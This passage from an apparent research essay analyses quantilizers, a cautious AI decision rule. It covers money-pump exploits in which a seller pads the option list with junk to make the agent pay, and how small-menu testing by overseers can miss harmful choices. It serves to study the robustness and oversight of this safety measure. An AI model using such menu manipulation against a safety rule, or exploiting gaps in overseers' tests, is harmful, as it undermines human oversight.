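The possibility premise can fail when an option's outcome depends on what else is on the menu. In an example of John Broome's that Gustafsson discusses, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering, but would go mountaineering if the only alternative were staying at home. These preferences only look cyclic, since staying at home is a different outcome in the two cases: turning down the mountains makes the person a coward, and turning down Rome doesn't. A quantilizer's inconsistency can't be explained this way, because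 its proxy utility gives an option the same score whatever else is on the menu.

### Keep or pay

Suppose a seller repeatedly asks a quantilizer for money and offers nothing in return. The quantilizer can keep its money, with a proxy utility of 0, or pay, with a proxy utility of −1. The base distribution gives the two options equal weight and q = 0.5, so keeping the money makes up the whole top half of the distribution and the quantilizer never pays.

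The seller now adds junk offers worth −10 each. The table shows the probability of each choice for different shares of junk.

| Share of junk | Keep | Pay | Junk | Seller's average income per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |

The seller does best when junk makes up exactly half of the base distribution. The quantilizer then pays in half of the rounds, so the seller earns about 50 over 100 rounds and never has to supply any junk.

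This loss is only an expected one, because the quantilizer might keep its money in any given round. Over 100 rounds, the seller earns between 40 and 60 about 96 per cent of the time. Rabinowicz describes money pumps and similar arguments as attempts to show that an agent will act to its *guaranteed* disadvantage, and keep-or-pay doesn't meet that standard. Gustafsson is more lenient and allows a variant in which the exploiter gets the money only with some probability but, like the seller here, risks nothing.

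Losing money also doesn't prove that a rule is inconsistent. A 1-quantilizer satisfies all three independence conditions when the weights are fixed, yet it pays half the time before the seller has added any offers. The ordinary quantilizer's inconsistency matters because it lets the seller raise their income above zero by adding offers that the quantilizer never accepts.

The money pump works only if the seller's offers enter the base distribution. If D gives equal weight to every option on a list, two junk offers are enough to make the quantilizer pay half the time at q = 0.5. Rewording the request for money instead of adding junk works even better. With nine versions of the request on the list, the quantilizer pays 80 per cent of the time. A smaller q makes the seller's task harder. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer never pays unless the list has more than 98 junk offers, and the seller needs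 198 to make it pay half the time.

If D models what people do, junk gets almost no weight, because hardly anyone accepts an offer that leaves them much worse off. Language models give it a weight somewhere in between. If junk had the same 6.8 per cent share as the off-topic padding in Rajput and colleagues' test, the seller would make about 0.07 a round.

The example also assumes that the quantilizer makes a new choice in every round. If it instead picked a plan for all 100 rounds from the top half of all possible plans, each equally likely, it would pay about 46 times even without any junk. Most plans involve paying about 50 times, and those in the top half usually involve paying only slightly fewer.

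A seller can make a guaranteed profit from a quantilizer that looks ahead. Before the first round, the seller offers to stay away for a fee of 20. Refusing has an expected loss of 50 over the next 100 rounds, so a quantilizer that counts those rounds ranks paying above refusing. If the base distribution gives each option a weight of 0.5, paying fills the top half and the quantilizer always pays. The seller could charge any fee below 50 without having to make any junk offers. The waiter's early offer of apple pie has the same form.

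### The quantilizer's ranking of lotteries

The main reply to these examples is that they misdescribe what a quantilizer chooses. It chooses a lottery, which assigns a probability to each option. By Taylor's second result, it always picks the lottery with the highest expected proxy utility among those that satisfy the caps P(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every option a. Reshaping D changes which lotteries the caps allow, but not how the quantilizer ranks them.

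To test this, economists would use the weak axiom of revealed preference. It says that someone who chooses x when y is available never chooses y when x is available. Call the set of allowed lotteries B(D), and assume that no two options have the same proxy utility, so that one lottery in B(D) is better than all the others. Suppose the quantilizer picks P from B(D₁), which also contains P′. Then

E_P[U] > E_P′[U].

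Neither side of this inequality depends on D₁. If some other set B(D₂) also contains both lotteries, P still beats P′ there, so the quantilizer doesn't pick P′. Its choices among lotteries therefore never violate the weak axiom. (If some options tie, it may switch between lotteries with equal expected utility, which costs it nothing by the proxy.)

*Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) points out that the weak axiom implies contraction consistency for anyone who chooses something from every menu. A quantilizer always has something to choose, because D itself satisfies the caps, so contraction consistency follows.

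In keep-or-pay, the caps on keeping and paying are both 1 before the seller adds junk, so the quantilizer may keep for certain. Once junk makes up half of the base distribution, the cap on keeping is 0.5. The quantilizer then accepts even odds of keeping and paying only because the caps exclude every lottery it ranks higher. Adding junk increases the number of options from two to three, but it also removes every lottery that gives keeping a probability above 0.5. Neither set of lotteries contains the other, so contraction consistency doesn't apply.

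Other consistent preferences can look inconsistent if we leave out part of what the agent is choosing. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) studies people who care about what would have happened if they had decided differently. Their choices can violate contraction consistency if an observer records only the actual outcomes.

A shopper who buys butter when their budget is large and margarine when it is small has the same preferences both times. A quantilizer is even more like a shopper under rationing, who has to fill a basket of fixed size, can take only a limited amount of each good, and starts with the best. If the butter ration is halved, the shopper takes more margarine.

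However, some patterns of purchases allow a money pump even when conditions change between purchases. According to *Revealed preference with optimal transport* (2024), a shopper's record is free of money pumps exactly when some well-behaved utility function explains every purchase as maximizing utility minus money spent. Buying tea at a price of 2 and not at 4 passes this test. But suppose the shopper buys tea when tea costs 3 and coffee 2, then buys coffee when coffee costs 3 and tea 2. A trader could buy each drink on the day it costs 2, for 4 in total, and sell them to the shopper for 6.

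### How much the reply settles

The comparison with a shopper is weakest on the point that matters most to the seller, which is control of the budget. A shop doesn't reduce its customers' budgets by stocking more goods, but a seller who adds junk to a quantilizer's menu lowers the caps on the probabilities of the other options. The seller can therefore constrain the quantilizer's choices even if its ranking is perfectly consistent.

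The reply also depends on treating the caps as limits rather than as part of what the agent wants. Kosoy's version replaces the caps with a penalty η on the highest ratio P(a)/D(a). With η = 0.3, its scores in keep-or-pay are as follows.

| Lottery | Score without junk | Score with half junk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep for certain | 0 − 0.3 × 2 = −0.6 | 0 − 0.3 × 4 = −1.2 |
| Even odds of keeping and paying | −0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.8 | −0.5 − 0.3 × 2 = −1.1 |

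Kosoy's version keeps for certain when there is no junk and takes even odds when there is, and no other lottery does better in either case. Both lotteries are available both times, so switching between them violates the weak axiom. The ordinary quantilizer makes the same choices here, guards against the same unknown costs, and loses the same amount of money. Only Kosoy's version has inconsistent preferences, because it treats caution as a preference, while the ordinary quantilizer treats it as a limit on its choices.

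Money-pump arguments may be stronger against Kosoy's version. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue that, under general conditions, people who avoid bets with unknown odds will give up something they could have kept for free and gain nothing in return. Kosoy's version loosely resembles these people, since it prepares for the worst hidden cost it could face.

The ordinary quantilizer has a good defense even when it pays the seller 20 to stay away. Under Gustafsson's principle, paying for something is irrational only if the agent had a free plan that it could intentionally follow. Here the free plan was to refuse the fee and then keep in all 100 rounds, but the caps rule that out when junk is on the menu. Gustafsson considers a similar objection on behalf of people with cyclic preferences, who can't rely on their future selves to stick to the free plan. The answer is that their own preferences put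 the plan out of reach. That answer doesn't apply to a quantilizer, because its obstacle is the caps. Paying the seller is more like paying a robber, which a perfectly rational person might do.

This means the quantilizer's preferences aren't at fault, but the money is still lost. Gustafsson says money-pump arguments are meant to show that inconsistent preferences are irrational, not that they are likely to have bad effects. A designer is mostly concerned with the effects. If a seller can drain an account by padding a list, it hardly matters whether we call the cause a preference or a constraint. The owner does get some protection in exchange, because halving the cap on keeping also halves the hidden cost that keeping could contribute. But the added junk is no evidence that keeping has become more dangerous, so the owner is paying for extra caution without any new reason for it.

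### What stops the seller

The fixed-cap rule always keeps its money in this example. Its reference measure gives keeping and paying a weight of 0.5 each, so both caps stay at 1 however much junk the seller adds. A rule that looks ahead therefore predicts that it will keep its money in every round, and the seller's threat gives it no reason to pay the fee. It refuses, as long as its caps also let it refuse for certain.

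A quantilizer whose base distribution ignores the seller's offers always keeps too, since its D is the same with and without the junk.

Both remedies bind the agent before the seller makes an offer. Gustafsson rejects this kind of defense when people say they would escape a money pump by binding themselves to a plan, because the original problem doesn't include that option. But the designer of a machine usually does have the option to bind it in advance.

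A quantilizer that ignores sellers also passes up any good offers they make. This is a real loss, but it isn't a money pump. Gustafsson doesn't count forgoing a sure gain as a sign of irrationality, because in some problems with endless offers, even an agent with impeccable preferences must forgo one.

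## Whether a rational chooser must ignore options it would not choose

Money-pump arguments support contraction consistency indirectly, by trying to show that a chooser who violates it can be made to lose money. The direct argument is that the best option in a large set is also the best in any part of the set that contains it. For example, the tallest person in a town is also the tallest person on their street.

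If x is the best option on menu T, nothing on T beats x. If every option on menu S is also on T, nothing on S beats x either. This argument is valid as long as "beats" means the same thing on both menus.

A quantilizer picks from the top fraction of a set rather than picking the best option, and an option in the top fraction of one set may not be in the top fraction of a smaller set. For example, a student in the top tenth of a country can be in the bottom half of a selective school. A rule that selects by top fraction can therefore violate contraction consistency without any error. This explains the violation, but justifying it requires a reason why an option's rank relative to the rest of the menu should matter.

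### Menus that change what the chooser knows or wants

R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa published two early counterexamples in 1957, which Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009) retell in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*. In one, a diner who can have steak or fish orders fish. The waiter then says the restaurant also has frog's legs and fried snails, and the diner switches to steak. The switch is reasonable because a poor kitchen would ruin a steak and, in the diner's experience, only good restaurants serve snails.

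Suppose a good steak is worth 10 to the diner, a ruined one 0 and the fish 6. If the diner thinks the restaurant has an even chance of being good, the steak is worth 5 on average. If seeing snails on the menu raises that chance to 0.9, the steak is worth 9 on average. A diner who maximizes expected value therefore orders the fish in the first case and the steak in the second.

Amartya Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) gives two similar cases. In one, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine. In the other, a polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl, but would take an apple if there were two. Sen concludes that judging whether a set of choices is consistent requires looking at something outside the choices, such as the chooser's aims, values or norms.

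Bhattacharyya and colleagues distinguish these cases by whether what the chooser cares about depends on the menu. The diner and the tea guest learn something from the menu, but they could state what they care about (good steak, respectable company) without mentioning it. The apple guest learns nothing new about apples, but follows a rule of manners that refers to what else is in the bowl.

Luce and Raiffa's second example also uses a standard that refers to the menu. An arbitrator settles a dispute by considering how far each side falls short of the most it could have got. Suppose two people have to divide 100 pounds and the arbitrator gives them 50 each. If a new rule limits the first person to 50, an equal split gives that person the most they could get, while the second is still 50 short. The arbitrator might then give the first person 40 and the second 60, even though the equal split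 is still available.

A quantilizer's standard looks like the arbitrator's, since the cutoff depends on everything else in the base distribution. The arbitrator compares outcomes with the alternatives because fairness seems to require it. That reason doesn't apply to a quantilizer, so the best defence of its behavior is that it resembles the diner's.

### Describing the options in full

The usual reply to these counterexamples is that they misdescribe the options. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) give this reply to the tea example. The guest most prefers tea in a home without cocaine, followed by staying at home, tea in a home where people use cocaine, and taking cocaine. Until the second offer, the guest doesn't know whether people in the host's home use cocaine. The offer reveals that they do, but it doesn't change the guest's ranking of the four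 outcomes.

The same strategy applies to John Broome's traveler, for whom staying at home is cowardly only if the alternative is mountaineering. But Broome also warned that this strategy can make the requirements of rationality vacuous, as Filipović discusses in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*. Bhattacharyya and colleagues show that if the description of each option includes the whole menu, nobody can violate contraction consistency. "An apple from a bowl of two" and "an apple from a bowl of one" are then different options, so no menu is part of any other. Even Morgenbesser's diner satisfies the condition, because blueberry pie counts as a separate dessert when cherry pie is also available.

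For the apple guest, Bossert and Suzumura prefer to keep the options as they are and let the norm remove some from the menu. The guest then chooses the best of those left. Without restrictions on norms, this approach too can explain any choice, because we can always invent a norm that forbids everything a person didn't choose and say they were indifferent among the rest. Bossert and Suzumura allow any norm in their formal model, though they don't suggest that every norm is desirable.

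Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that real people break norms when they want something enough. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years may well take the last one. A quantilizer never exceeds its caps, so the model fits it better than it fits people. The caps forbid some lotteries, and the quantilizer takes the best of the others. This was also the main reply to the money pump, but it doesn't settle whether the caps should change when someone adds worthless options to the menu.

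Broome's own solution, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), was to treat two outcomes as different only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. By this test, good steak and ruined steak are different outcomes, but blueberry pie is the same outcome whether or not cherry pie is also available. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* defends the more permissive view that any coherent preferences are acceptable. It argues that standard decision theory already assumes that a problem's description includes everything relevant to the agent.

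This disagreement is hard to settle when the chooser is a person because, as Bhattacharyya and colleagues note, an economist who sees someone choose inconsistently can never be certain that the person has no further concern that explains it. With a quantilizer, we know that the rule is meant to score well on the proxy while limiting hidden costs. The proxy gives an option the same score on every menu, so under either view an extra option can be relevant only if it changes what we should believe about hidden costs.

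### Base probability as evidence of safety

How common an action is could matter to a rational chooser if common actions tend to be safer than rare ones. Carey argues that a good teacher can leave something out of the instructions only if they demonstrate it by example. If people often did something very harmful, the average hidden cost of their actions would be high. So if we trust that the average is low, we can infer that no common action is very harmful.

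Suppose the average hidden cost of sampling from D is at most k. Since no hidden cost is negative, a single option can't contribute more than the whole average, so D(x)c(x) ≤ k and therefore

c(x) ≤ k/D(x).

With k = 1, an option that people choose a fifth of the time has a hidden cost of at most 5, and one that they choose once in a million times has a hidden cost of at most a million. Multiplying an option's highest possible cost, k/D(x), by the cap on its probability, D(x)/q, gives k/q for every option. The cap is therefore inversely proportional to how bad the option could be.

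A change in D can therefore be relevant as the snails were. If we learn that people choose an option half as often as we thought, it could be twice as harmful as we thought, so halving its cap is reasonable.

Changing a choice because of a new option that isn't chosen can also be unreasonable. Suppose a chooser ranks lotteries over options by the worst expected result compatible with what it knows. If a new option z joins the menu and the chooser learns nothing about the old options, every lottery over the old options keeps its value. If the best lottery on the new menu gives z no probability, it was already available on the old menu and must have been the best there too. So, ties aside, such a chooser can't change its choice because of an option it doesn't choose unless it has learned something about the old options.

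This argument supports contraction consistency for lotteries, but not regularity for the options themselves. Adding an option that the chooser does pick can raise another option's probability, even when the addition provides no new information. This happened with Kosoy's version when a rare option with a utility of 10 joined the five-option menu, and it would also happen if the old weights were not rescaled. The new option is so good that it is worth accepting a higher limit on hidden cost to give it more probability, and the higher limit allows a to have more probability too. This choice violates regularity, but it does not seem irrational.

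### When a change in the base distribution is news

Whether the informational defence works depends on why D changed. It works most clearly when D changed because of new evidence about an option. In the five-option example, moving 0.1 of base probability from a to e made the 0.4-quantilizer pick c a quarter of the time, although nothing about c had changed. Suppose we made this change because a better survey found that people choose a only 10 per cent of the time. We now have less reason to think a is safe, so its cap falls from 0.5 to 0.25. Option b is already at its cap, so the remaining quarter goes to c, which is reasonable even if our opinion of c has not improved.

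D can also change because people behave differently on a different menu, and this can be useful, as the last apple shows. Suppose the proxy ranks having an apple above having nothing and leaves out manners. When there are two apples, people take each with probability 0.3 and take nothing with probability 0.4. When only one is left, they take it 2 per cent of the time. A 0.1-quantilizer that uses the right record of people's choices for each menu always takes an apple when there are two, but takes the last one only a fifth of the time. If it picks evenly between two apples, adding the second raises the first one's probability from 0.2 to 0.5. This violates regularity, but it is what we want, because the quantilizer's choices now reflect some of people's manners.

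A base distribution with fixed weights would be consistent across menus but would lose this information, which is a drawback when people have good reasons to be inconsistent. If we remove one apple from the record for two apples and rescale, the other gets a base probability of 0.43, so the quantilizer always takes the last apple. The fixed-cap rule does the same if its caps come from that record.

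People don't always have good reasons for choosing differently when the menu changes. A decoy can change which wine shoppers buy without changing how good or safe any of the wines are. In the decoy example, b's share of human choices fell from 0.5 to 0.43, which lowered its cap. If b's hidden cost is the same on both menus, this drop is no reason to think worse of b, since people still choose it half the time when the decoy is absent. If the hidden cost depends on the menu, as with the last apple, the old record isn't enough to judge b on the new menu. A designer therefore needs to know why people's choices changed, which can't be learned from the frequencies alone.

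The defence fails when someone adds junk options and the designer merely rescales the base probabilities. Suppose k = 1 and junk takes half of the base distribution, so that a's base probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1. The quantilizer now treats a as if its hidden cost could be as high as 10. But adding junk doesn't weaken the original evidence that this cost is at most 5.

A designer could avoid the mistake by updating k along with D. If the junk is harmless and makes up a share ε of the new distribution, the average hidden cost under that distribution is at most (1 − ε)k. To keep the limit on expected hidden cost at k/q, the designer should reduce the fraction from q to (1 − ε)q, which is what the fixed-cap rule does. On this argument, the caps should stay fixed because the evidence hasn't changed.

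Adding 1,000 records of e to a log of 1,000 choices halves the base probability of every other option. If the new records are real choices by the same kind of people in the same kind of situation, they are evidence that people choose a less often than the old log suggested, but they are not if someone pasted them in. A quantilizer that uses only the frequencies responds the same way in both cases, even though different responses can be appropriate. This illustrates Sen's claim that we can't judge consistency from the choices alone.

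Tampering with the options could give the chooser relevant information. The tea guest learns something about the host from an offer of cocaine, and a buyer learns something about a seller from a list full of terrible offers. But a suspicious buyer would become less willing to deal with that seller, whereas the quantilizer in the keep-or-pay example becomes more likely to pay, because junk options lower the cap on its probability of keeping the money.

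The defence does not apply if D gives equal weight to everything on a list, because equal weights are no evidence of safety.

### When hidden effects can be good

Inferring that an option is safe because it is common also requires assuming that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. If some options have hidden benefits, those benefits can offset the harm from a common option, so the average under D can be acceptable even when that option is very harmful. Carey's theorems show how much this assumption matters to the case for quantilizing.

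The next table applies them to the five-option example, where the average hidden effect under D is no worse than −0.4. Each entry is the lowest expected sum of proxy utility and hidden effect that the rule could get.

| Possible hidden effects | Copying D | 0.4-quantilizer | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of any size, no benefits | 2.6 | 3.5 | 3 |
| Harms up to 2, benefits of any size | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3 |
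| Harms up to 10, benefits of any size | 2.6 | −5.5 | −5 |
| Harms and benefits of any size | 2.6 | No limit | No limit |

The quantilizer has the best guarantee only in the first row. In the second row, suppose a and b each have a hidden harm of 2, and e has a hidden benefit of 2. The average under D is then −0.4, as required. The quantilizer picks only a and b, so it gets the full harm and none of the benefit, for a total of 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. A maximizer's harm is also at most 2, and its proxy score is higher.

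Carey's proof for this kind of case splits any rule into a part that copies D and a part that doesn't. Some pattern of hidden effects always limits the rule to a weighted average of what copying and maximizing can guarantee. A compromise therefore can't guarantee more than the better of the two, though which one is better depends on how large the harms can be.

If actions can have benefits that the utility function omits, the designer loses both the best argument for quantilizing and the reason to treat base probability as evidence of safety. Ruling out such benefits is a demanding assumption for an agent with wide powers, since people's ordinary actions have many good effects that nobody writes into a utility function. The assumption is more plausible for a narrow task, where the designer can list most of the benefits but not everything that might go wrong.

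Carey's three experiments are early evidence that quantilizing can help in practice, but they hardly test this assumption. They were also small. Carey personally made all the recordings of the car in the valley, and made those of the hopping robot with a student volunteer in about four hours.

A quantilizer clearly beat imitation only on the hopping robot, because human runs with more forward lean, the proxy, also tended to be better runs. Selecting the top runs by the proxy therefore selected good examples to imitate. On pinball, the only task that meets the theory's assumption, no clear trend appeared as q changed. Carey also used a single set of recordings for each task, so the results don't show what happens when someone adds to the base distribution.

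### Other assumptions about the proxy's errors

Quantilizing is the best rule when the designer knows the average size of the proxy's errors under D but nothing about where they are. A designer who knows more should use a different rule.

Suppose the designer of the five-option example finds that scores of 5 usually come from scoring mistakes, and so deducts 3 points from any option with that score. Option a drops to 2, level with d, leaving b and c at the top. A 0.4-quantilizer that uses the corrected scores picks b and c half the time each and never picks a. It therefore excludes both the top and the bottom of the distribution as ranked by the original proxy.

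Choosing at random is unnecessary when the designer knows enough. Suppose some plans are worth exactly what they score, faulty plans are worth nothing, and the designer knows how common each kind is.

| Score | Genuine plans | Faulty plans | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 1 | 7.2 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 |

The best choice is any plan that scores 8. Adding a thousand plans that score 1 doesn't change this, because the expected worth of a plan that scores 8 stays the same. Choosing a plan with the highest expected worth satisfies contraction consistency as long as the designer's estimates for each score stay the same.

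It relies heavily on those estimates. If four plans with a score of 8 were actually faulty, the expected worth of a plan with that score would drop to about 5.5, and a plan that scores 9 would be the better choice. A quantilizer needs much less information, which is the main reason to accept its randomness. But a designer who can't say where the errors are can still remember what D looked like before the junk was added, so not knowing about the errors justifies having caps but not lowering them arbitrarily.

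### Prediction and oversight

The defence so far has been about whether a chooser has good reasons for what it does. People who supervise a machine also care whether they can predict what it will do. A rule whose choices depend on how someone has listed the options is hard to predict, even if each choice is rational.

Contraction consistency makes testing easier. If a system with this property never picks some harmful option from a small menu, adding more options won't make it pick that one. Regularity gives a stronger assurance, because adding options then can't raise the harmful option's probability above its level in the small test. An inspector could therefore learn a lot about a system with thousands of options by testing it on a few at a time.

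Testing a quantilizer on a small menu doesn't show which options it will avoid on a larger one. Suppose an inspector tests a 0.1-quantilizer on menus of ten equally weighted options, and the second-best option is harmful. The best option fills the top tenth by itself, so the quantilizer never picks the harmful one. In use, the menu has 100 equally weighted options, and the same two options are still ranked first and second. The top tenth now contains ten options, so the quantilizer picks the harmful one 10 per cent of the time.

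An inspector who can see the base distribution for the real menu can calculate every choice probability exactly, or use D(x)/q as a quick upper limit. Quantilizers are more transparent in this respect than most people, since a waiter who knows nothing about the diner's views on snails can't predict the switch to steak. But an inspector can't simply read off a language model's distribution over long plans, and that distribution may change if someone edits the list of options or the text around it.

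The freedom to redescribe options is also more troubling when the chooser is a machine than when it is a dinner guest. If every odd choice might reflect some concern that the observer has missed, no choice counts as a fault. That may be the right attitude towards a stranger's taste in food, but a machine's overseer needs to be able to call some behavior a malfunction. The overseer therefore has a reason, separate from rationality, to insist on consistency.

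Insisting on independence of irrelevant alternatives everywhere would mean giving up what the quantilizer learned about the last apple. A less drastic policy is to keep the caps fixed by default and require a stated reason for every change, such as a new survey or a record of what people choose from the new menu. An inspector could then check the reason as well as the choice. Someone would still have to decide which reasons are good enough, and a seller who wants the caps changed would have an incentive to supply convincing ones.
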